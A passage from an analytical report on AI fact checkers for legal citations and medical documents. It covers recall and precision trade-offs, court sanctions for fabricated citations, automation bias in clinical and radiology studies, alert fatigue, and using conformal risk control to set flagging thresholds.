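The tests date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the problem has not gone away. According to Demir, a federal court in New York dealt with an example in October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. The person who wrote the filings had relied on Westlaw's AI for statements of law and admitted not checking them. Vaquill AI found 117 entries in Charlotin's database that involve an American lawyer and name the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many lawyers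 used the same products without trouble.

### Why lawyers overestimate recall

Lawyers misjudged the recall of search software long before LLMs. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of a search system that held about 40,000 documents for the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and their staff kept revising the searches until the lawyers were satisfied that they had reached that level. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge those too.

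Across the requests analyzed, precision averaged 79% but recall only about 20%. For every 100 relevant documents, the searches returned about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant. The lawyers could see that four in five results were useful, but not that 80 relevant documents were still in the database. Wording was a large part of the problem. The case concerned an accident, but people involved wrote about an "event", a "situation" or a "problem", and nobody had thought to search for all of these terms.

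Courts now expect better evidence than a lawyer's impression that a document search was thorough. In American litigation, each side must make a reasonable search for documents the other side requests, and when software does much of the sorting, the parties often agree on a test of its recall. A federal court in Chicago adopted an influential protocol for this in 2018, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. An expert reviews 3,000 documents without knowing how they were classified: 500 that reviewers marked as relevant, 500 that they rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. The last sample is used to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, which is called an elusion test. The other two test the human reviewers.

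Under the protocol, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the others contain. The same standard would be sensible for a fact checker. A vendor that showed a blind sample of passed citations, with the missed errors sorted by type, would provide much better evidence than most published benchmarks do.

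### Who answers for a missed error

A recall of 80% may be enough for document review because the law requires only a reasonable search. Courts are much less forgiving about citations, which are the lawyer's own statements to the court. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool wrote or checked it.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), as quoted by Vaquill AI, makes managing lawyers responsible for a clear policy on generative AI and accepts that some tools and tasks need more checking than others. A firm might use this to justify skimming an AI summary of its own files, but that justification would be weak for a brief, since courts have insisted that lawyers read every authority they cite.

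*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision by the California Court of Appeal, is the closest case to a test of whether checking a brief with software excuses a lawyer for its errors. The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and then run them through other AI programs to check for errors. Of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and faulted him for not reading the cases himself, reasoning that would also apply to a lawyer who relied on a dedicated citation checker. The case is little evidence of how well such checkers work, because he used general AI programs.

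But the court refused to make him pay the other side's costs. *Is this Citation on Point?* notes that the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations and seem to have learned of them only from the court. Lawyers may therefore have reason to run a checker on their opponents' briefs too.

Lawyers also remain responsible for errors when their AI tool comes from a respected vendor. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill AI, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Lawyers are responsible for fictitious citations whether or not AI produced them. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two in a brief whose author denied using generative AI for that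 section. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where they came from. The court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

States are adopting or proposing rules that require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". According to Demir, California's bar has proposed a similar duty, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lookup tool would help with only part of each requirement.

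The penalties vary. By October 2026, Vaquill AI had counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers, of which 116 record a professional sanction. Among entries that list a monetary amount, the median is $3,000 and the highest, in *Couvrette*, is about $110,000. The lawyer's response can matter as much as the error. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, but said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected the filing.

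### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can lead a lawyer to drop a valid authority. One brief in Liu and colleagues' benchmark cites *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision with a Westlaw number. CourtListener returned no match for that number. The GPT-5 agent then searched the web, found the same citation in a document from another federal court, and correctly concluded that the case is real. A lawyer who trusted the lookup alone might have deleted the citation and weakened the argument. In an opponent's brief, the same mistake might have led the lawyer to accuse them of inventing a case.

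The test set contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. A label such as "could not verify" would be more accurate than "hallucinated" and would prompt the lawyer to check other sources.

A lawyer with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription may be able to resolve a false alarm in a few minutes, and has to read the case anyway. Checking is harder for people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted. Few have a subscription, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. Someone who can't afford to check a flagged citation has to drop it or risk that it is wrong.

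Demir puts a missed error and a false alarm on one scale:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. In Demir's test, a model reads a passage in which a court cites a case, then chooses what that case held from five options or answers "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the right holding is missing. Six LLMs nevertheless picked one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those passages.

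The best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of passages and led to a needless review in 3.0%. Demir then accepted its answer only when a second, much cheaper model chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4% and needless reviews rose to 12.7%, so in every 100 passages, about ten extra reviews prevented nine wrong citations. The second model is therefore worth adding when k exceeds about 1.1.

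Demir knows of no study that measures k in legal work, and k surely differs between an internal memo and an appellate brief. A $3,000 fine would pay for many ten-minute lookups, which suggests that k is often far above 1.1 for anything a lawyer files. When Demir set k to 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

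## Testing what people do with claims the checker passes

When a checker has moderate recall, review by a doctor or lawyer helps only if they read the claims it passed about as carefully as they would without a checker. This matters because the usual defense of moderate recall is that they have to read the text anyway.

### When the pair finds fewer errors than the reader alone

Call the checker's recall r, and let h be the share of errors that the reader finds among the claims the checker passes. If the reader also deals correctly with every flag, then

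share of errors the pair finds = r + (1 − r)h.

If a text contains 100 false claims, a checker with 47% recall, which Vladika and colleagues' system had on its test set, would flag 47 and pass 53. A reader who finds 60% of errors unaided would find about 32 of those 53 if they stayed just as alert, so together they would find about 79. If the reader relaxed and found only 20% of the errors the checker passed, together they would find about 58, fewer than the 60 the reader would have found alone.

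Let u be the share of errors that the reader finds unaided. The pair breaks even when r + (1 − r)h = u, which gives

h = (u − r) / (1 − r).

In this example, the reader's detection rate on passed claims could fall from 60% to about 25% (0.13 / 0.53) before the checker did net harm.

| Reader finds unaided | Checker's recall | Rate on passed errors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
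| 60% | 47% | 25% |
| 60% | 80% | 0%, and the pair finds at least 80% |
| 90% | 47% | 81% |
| 20% | 47% | 0%, and the pair finds at least 47% |

A checker whose recall is higher than the reader's own detection rate can't reduce the total number of errors caught, as long as the reader acts on its flags. Careful readers have the most to lose, because for someone who finds 90% of errors alone, even a small lapse in attention can reduce that total.

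The share of errors people catch without help varies a lot. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the typical first annotator caught only about 20% of the errors in medical answers, and almost any checker would help such a reader. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who hadn't been told what to look for rarely noticed invented citation details, and one noticed only because the error was in the expert's own name.

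Other reviewers do much better. According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

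In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an LLM tells them, 51% said they verify selectively and 11% said they never verify.

### Missing prompts in mammography

Radiology has decades of experience with software that flags some problems and misses others. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a human reader then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. A British trial found that the marks made no significant difference to readers' average performance, but the software missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) then studied how the software's failures affect readers' decisions.

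They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately chose many that the software had got wrong. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without the marks.

| What the software did | Cancers | Readers with marks called back | Readers without marks called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
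| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Detection fell by more than half for cancers on unmarked mammograms. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the films, but detection was still lower, at 33% against 54%, after Alberdi and colleagues excluded six such cases.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with marks did somewhat worse even on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the groups differed in skill. The overall fall from 68% to 52% exaggerates the harm in ordinary use, because the software failed on two thirds of these cancers. The figures for unmarked cancers are more useful, since they show how people may respond when the software misses something.

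Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The software usually marked about two areas per case, most of them harmless, so a mammogram without marks stood out. They point out that relying on the absence of marks could be reasonable if the software seldom misses a cancer.

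The readers don't seem to have realized how often it was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

The table also shows a problem with the simple calculation above. Readers working without the software's marks found 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 46% of those on mammograms it had left unmarked. Errors that a checker misses may likewise be harder for people to find. Suppose the reader with a 60% detection rate would find 80% of the errors that the checker flags and 42% of those it passes. A fully attentive reader working with the checker would then find 69 of the 100 errors instead of 79. The break-even point is still 25%, but the reader now starts from 42%, so a smaller lapse in attention would bring them down to it.

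Later studies are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite a large study by Lehman and colleagues in which CAD did not improve screening. Losses on unmarked cancers could have offset gains on marked ones, but the software could also have had little effect. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found a strong link between marks and decisions to call women back, both for cancers and for normal cases, though the software and the readers may have been responding to the same suspicious features.

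Whether people review the material before or after seeing the software's output seems to matter. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that the software marked correctly, 11% compared with 6%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar effect with LLMs, in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. A hospital could therefore hide a checker's flags until the doctor has read the draft once, although this would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

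### Trust in checked and cited answers

Claim-by-claim checking can greatly increase trust. In a randomized trial reported in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI advice on cancer treatment. When the advice came as separate claims, each linked to a guideline, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining the advice.

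These results are about trust, and the trial's abstract gives no figures on whether the clinicians' decisions improved or whether they trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice. The result is excellent if trust rose only for correct recommendations, but if it rose equally for all of them, clinicians would trust about two and a half times as many wrong recommendations as before. This matters in practice to anyone who might use a system like Vladika and colleagues' checker, which has moderate recall and shares six authors with the trial.

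Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure correctness. They built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

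Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Good outcome | With perceived support | Without perceived support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Physician switches to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
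| Physician right, CORA wrong | Physician keeps the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seems to support an answer from CORA may reassure a reader much as a pass from a fact checker would, although CORA is not a fact checker. On average the physicians had good reason to feel reassured. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought the citations supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Trusting answers that seemed well supported helped the physicians correct their own mistakes, but it also led them to give up right answers.

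The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The comparison was also not randomized, because the physicians decided which citations were supportive. Wrong answers that looked well supported may have come up on harder questions, where the physicians were less sure to begin with. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group that only got a second look at each question, so some of the rise in accuracy may have come just from reconsidering the questions.

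Randomized trials give firmer evidence that wrong AI advice does harm. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations reduced the accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

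The kind of evidence shown beside an AI answer affects how well people detect errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge AI answers about science articles, where 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by an LLM. Paragraphs and explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the whole article, but people with the explanations were less likely to detect errors. The LLM was told to justify each answer, which probably made its explanations more one-sided than a good checker's would be.

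LMU Klinikum (2026) reports a study in which step-by-step explanations improved physicians' diagnoses, while short answers could encourage misplaced confidence. One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning shows assumptions a doctor can question, whereas a justification mostly gives reasons to accept the answer.

Even accurate pointers to the evidence can make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked LLM answers about 15 seconds faster when the program highlighted the supporting facts, but the highlights also made them more inclined to believe the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one warning about the LLM's uncertainty for the whole answer reported using the source links more often than people who saw warnings on individual relationships within it. Marking each claim separately may thus lead some readers to think the checking has been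 done for them.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found a better effect from ordinary search results, which helped people detect hallucinations. The search results also lowered people's opinion of the LLM, so vendors have an incentive to leave them out.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result for checkers. In this randomized trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

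People in this trial did better with a checker's signal than without one, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The advice was also wrong half the time, so a warning had far more chances to be useful than it would in most clinics.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

The formula for the pair assumes that the reader acts on every correct flag, but hospitals have long found that people don't. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy, a dose or an interaction, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

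Doctors often override severe warnings too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. One combination of blood thinners triggered almost half of the alerts.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended, so many doctors had taken the warning into account. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

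Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care, after designers had screened out many unimportant ones. Prescribers still accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers looked at 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, leading clinicians to overlook important alerts.

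More selective alerts may get a better response. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, so the setting matters as well as the quality of the alert. Most overrides were for patients who had taken such painkillers before.

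To include ignored flags, let a be the share of correct flags that the reader acts on:

share of errors the pair finds = ar + (1 − r)h.

Suppose a second checker has a recall of 80%, but raises so many false alarms that the reader acts on only half of its correct flags. If the reader also finds 20% of the errors the checker passes, together they find 0.5 × 80% + 20% × 20%, or 44% of all errors. With the precise checker, which has a recall of 47%, they find 57.6%, assuming the reader acts on all its flags. The second checker leads to a better result only if the reader acts on more than 67% of its correct flags.

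High precision is therefore valuable even to someone who cares only about missed errors, because it helps keep a close to 100%. But it can't make up for a low h. A checker whose flags are always right may even lower h, if its reliability leads people to trust everything it passes.

### What to tell the reader about a passed claim

Patterson and Kunar tested how the wording of a message affects what people miss. In four experiments, 152 people without medical training looked for simulated cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. The software correctly reported 20 of the 30 cancers and raised 90 false alarms on the 270 normal images.

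| Experiment | Message when the software suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and they raised no fewer false alarms. The first design, which gave either a definite warning or no message, led to the fewest misses. Each experiment had different participants, and radiologists may react differently, but the result is a good reason not to put a green tick on every claim the checker passes.

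The traffic light in the trial with 72 physicians also appeared on every case, and it helped. But that trial compared it with no signal, so a warning shown only on doubtful cases might have helped more.

A fact checker may also mislead people about the claims it leaves unmarked. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, discusses a similar "implied truth effect", in which people assume that a platform labels every false claim and so believe the unlabeled ones.

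The wording should also match what the checker did. "No problem found" is accurate only if the checker compared the claim with a source, and even then a reader could easily take it to mean "correct". "Not checked" is accurate for claims that extraction skipped or a filter rejected, and "no source found" for claims where retrieval found nothing. If all these claims look alike, readers can't tell which ones were never checked. Patterson and Kunar did not test "not checked", but it at least gives no reassurance. Readers might soon stop noticing it if most claims in a text carried it.

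Labeling a claim "verified" overstates what the check established if an error-flagging checker only failed to flag it. If the checker found a supporting passage, showing it lets readers judge for themselves, although Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a passage on the right topic can still persuade someone of a wrong answer.

A notice about the checker's limits may help too. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Patterson and Kunar report that people relied less on CAD when researchers described it as more fallible. A fact checker could display a blunt notice such as "This tool misses about half of all false claims."

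A hospital or law firm can test its own interface before relying on it. It could randomly assign staff to read practice documents with or without the checker's output, using documents with known errors that the checker misses. The difference between the shares of these errors that the two groups find shows how much the checker reduces readers' attention. With 100 independent errors per group, each share would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or more if a few readers account for most of the results. That would be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 25%, but not a fall of a few points. The documents should also contain errors that the checker flags, so that the test also measures how much the checker helps.

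## Setting the threshold and deciding whether the checker is good enough

A developer can usually make a checker flag more claims or fewer, and each setting has its own precision and recall. Published figures apply only to the setting the researchers tested, so a buyer should ask why they chose it and whether another would suit the job better.

### How a setting trades precision against recall

Many checkers give each claim a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and flag the claims that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds flags without removing any, so recall can't fall, but precision usually falls because the newly flagged claims have lower suspicion scores.

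If a checker only answers "true" or "false", the developer can run it several times on each claim and choose how many runs must flag a claim for it to count as flagged. Suppose each run flags 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and the runs make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, the required number of flags greatly affects how many false claims the checker catches and how many true ones it wrongly flags.

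| Flag a claim if | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three runs flags it | 47 | 135 | 26% | 94% |
| At least two runs flag it | 32 | 7 | 82% | 65% |
| All three runs flag it | 11 | 0 | 99% | 22% |

Runs of the same model share many mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller. When Vladika and colleagues had the same LLM judge each claim repeatedly, F1 rose slightly but recall fell, and they went back to a single verdict. Recall may have fallen because majority voting usually misses an error that only one run in three flags.

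Changing the prompt has a similar effect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which could be asked for only the most critical and certain problems or for as many findings as possible. Vladika and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in their prompts. The error counts below assume 1,000 claims, 8% of them false, as in their validation set.

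| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 44% | 45 | 2 |
| 1 | 71% | 62% | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 61% | 78% | 18 | 40 |

Only about 34 of the 428 validation claims were false, so the rise in recall from 44% to 78% amounts to roughly a dozen claims. The researchers also put examples in the prompt used to generate the answers, so the text being checked may have differed across the three settings. Most of the gain did not carry over to the test set, where recall with four examples was 47%.

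Some changes improve both precision and recall, and a developer should try those before trading one for the other. Vladika and colleagues improved both with a fresh retrieval for each claim, and Trębacz and colleagues did so by letting their reviewer see the whole code repository and run the code.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

Let M be the cost of a missed error and A the cost of a false alarm. For N claims with error prevalence q, recall r and precision p,

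cost = N × [M × q(1 − r) + A × qr(1 − p)/p].

M should leave out the time it would have taken to fix the error, since someone has to spend that time if the checker catches it.

In Vladika and colleagues' figures, going from no examples to four prevents about 27 misses and adds about 38 false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 38/27, or about 1.4, times as bad as a false alarm. Using one example is best only if a miss is between about 1.3 and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

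The break-even point depends on prevalence:

break-even M/A = (1 − q)/q × (rise in the share of true claims flagged) / (rise in recall).

The prompt without examples flags about 0.2% of true claims, and the prompt with four examples flags about 4.3%. If only 2% of claims were false, a miss would have to be about 6 times as bad as a false alarm to justify switching to the four-example prompt. If 1% were false, it would have to be about 12 times as bad. If a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, missing a wrong dose is easily more than 12 times as bad, but missing a harmless slip in wording is less than 6 times as bad. A developer who can tell dose claims from the rest could therefore set a lower threshold for flagging doses alone.

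Vladika and colleagues favored recall partly because they expected the rewriting step to keep A in the formula close to zero. With GPT-4o, it mostly did. But when other models did the checking and rewriting, Llama 3 70B turned half of the true claims it had wrongly flagged into false ones, while MedGemma 27B did this to 44% and Qwen 3 32B to none. Each share comes from a handful of claims, but the results are reason enough to measure the damage before assuming that false alarms are harmless.

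### When precision should come first

The best case for precision comes from software. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, so a reviewer with modest recall that engineers trust will prevent more bugs than a sensitive one they ignore. They wanted each flag to be worth more than it costs:

value of a flag = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the chance that the flag is right, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of verifying it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

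P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose verifying a flag takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If catching the error saves 20 minutes, a flag is worth raising only when it has at least a 40% chance of being right. If catching the error saves the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, a 1% chance is enough. So the argument for precision depends on missed errors doing fairly little harm, which is often true of code that engineers will test and can repair later, but much less often true of a prescription.

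P also refers to the individual flag, not to the checker's average precision. In the calculation above, going from no examples to four added about 65 flags per 1,000 claims. Only 42% of those added flags were right, although precision over all the flags was 61%.

OpenAI's experience suggests that engineers will accept a code reviewer that favors precision. Engineers at the company changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. These figures don't show how many bugs it missed, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They put recall first instead for the automated checks used in training a model, where no engineer has to read the false alarms.

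In medicine and law, there are three situations in which precision might reasonably come first.

- **Reviewers are scarce.** Per 1,000 claims, Vladika and colleagues' prompt without examples would raise about 37 flags, 35 of them right. The prompt with four would raise about 102, of which 62 are right. A reviewer with time for only 40 flags would find 35 errors with the precise setting and about 24 with the sensitive one, if they picked flags at random. The sensitive setting needs at least 58 reviews to catch up. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the checker can rank its flags, because the reviewer can start with the most suspicious.
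- **The checker rewrites text without asking anyone.** Precision then protects true claims from damage. This matters most when errors are rare and the rewriting model often spoils what it touches.
- **Someone independently reviews the whole text anyway.** If that person finds a share h of the errors the checker passes, each miss costs only (1 − h) times as much. With h at 90%, the break-even point in the example rises from 1.4 false alarms to 14. But h has to come from a test with the checker switched on, since readers may relax when they see few flags.

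### Working backwards from a tolerable error rate

A buyer who can't put a price on a missed error can instead decide what residual error rate, e, would be tolerable. One reasonable starting point is the error rate in the same kind of document when the hospital's or firm's own staff write it. Solving the residual error formula for recall gives

required recall = (q − e) / (q × (1 − e/p)).

The table uses a precision of 100%, but at 50% the 81% in the middle row would only rise to 82%.

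| Claims false before checking | To leave 1% false | To leave 0.5% false | To leave 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 75% | 95% |
| 5% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

A checker with 50% recall falls short of every target in the table, though only narrowly in the easiest case. Most buyers of such a checker would probably benefit more from a more accurate AI writer than from a slightly better checker.

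Targets for whole documents are stricter. If a discharge summary has 36 claims, 5% of them false, and errors are independent, a checker needs about 97% recall to keep the chance of a remaining error to no more than 5%. No checker for natural errors described so far has shown recall that high, so a hospital with this target needs people to read the summaries.

The tolerable rate also depends on the kind of error, so recall may need to be much higher for errors about allergies than for errors about the dates of past appointments.

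### Conformal risk control

Once a buyer has chosen a tolerable miss rate, conformal risk control offers a way to find a threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method for any score that measures loss and never gets worse as the system becomes more cautious. For a fact checker, it works like this:

1. Experts label the claims in n calibration documents as true or false.
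2. The checker gives every claim a suspicion score.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer calculates what share of each document's false claims the checker would miss.
4. The developer adds up those shares, adds 1, and divides by n + 1.
5. The developer picks the highest threshold at which the result is no more than the target, α, and applies it to new documents.

The extra 1 covers the case where the checker misses every error in the next document. This safety margin shrinks as n grows. Suppose a hospital has 99 labeled notes, each with at least one false claim, and wants to miss no more than 10% of a note's false claims on average.

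| Flag claims scoring at least | Average share missed | Share after adding the margin | Flags per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 22.2% | 23.0% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 10.6% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 8.1% | 9.0% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 9 |

The hospital should choose the 0.4 threshold. The 0.5 threshold meets the target on the calibration notes, but not once the margin is included. Even if the checker missed nothing, a 10% target would need at least 9 calibration notes and a 1% target at least 99.

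Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing 10% of the polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains the guarantee in terms familiar to doctors, noting that controlling the miss rate at α means controlling sensitivity at 1 − α.

If the calibration set includes notes without errors, those notes count as having no misses and pull the average miss rate down. When only 30% of notes contain a false claim, the checker could miss a third of the errors in those notes and still average 10% over all notes. The hospital in the example avoids this by calibrating only on notes with errors.

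The guarantee is also an average over documents, so the miss rate may be higher for some wards or types of error. It holds only if the calibration set is effectively a random sample from the calibration and new documents combined.

### What the guarantee costs in practice

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin et al., 2026) applied conformal risk control to AI-written medical summaries. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, GPT-5 labeled the unsupported sentences, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored each sentence five times. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged hallucination. The precision figures below are approximations derived from the paper's other numbers.

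| Source of the summaries | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Sentences flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 28% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 22% |
| Long discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 36% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 49% |

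The method met its target on all five sets, but more than half of the flags were false alarms. Thresholds chosen to maximize F1 did worse on safety, missing the target in 22 of 30 tests, which covered omissions as well as hallucinations. Withholding every doubtful summary in full also met the target, but would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of all summaries.

Calibration can't make a weak checker useful. When Bedi and colleagues used the small model Qwen3.5-4B on the summaries of conversations and hospital stays, the only threshold that met the target flagged every sentence.

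The 15% is also measured against GPT-5's labels, and on the conversation summaries GPT-5 found only about half of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians found. The thresholds still flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations (88%) that clinicians marked across 46 documents, although more than half of those documents came from the calibration set. When the researchers added labeling errors on the kinds of hallucinations that GPT-5-mini tends to miss, the share of long discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. Using clinicians' labels for calibration would remove this risk but would take more expert time.

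The guarantee can also fail when the documents differ from those used for calibration. A threshold calibrated on short discharge records left an unflagged hallucination in 17.5% of the long ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a related method that filters out doubtful claims.

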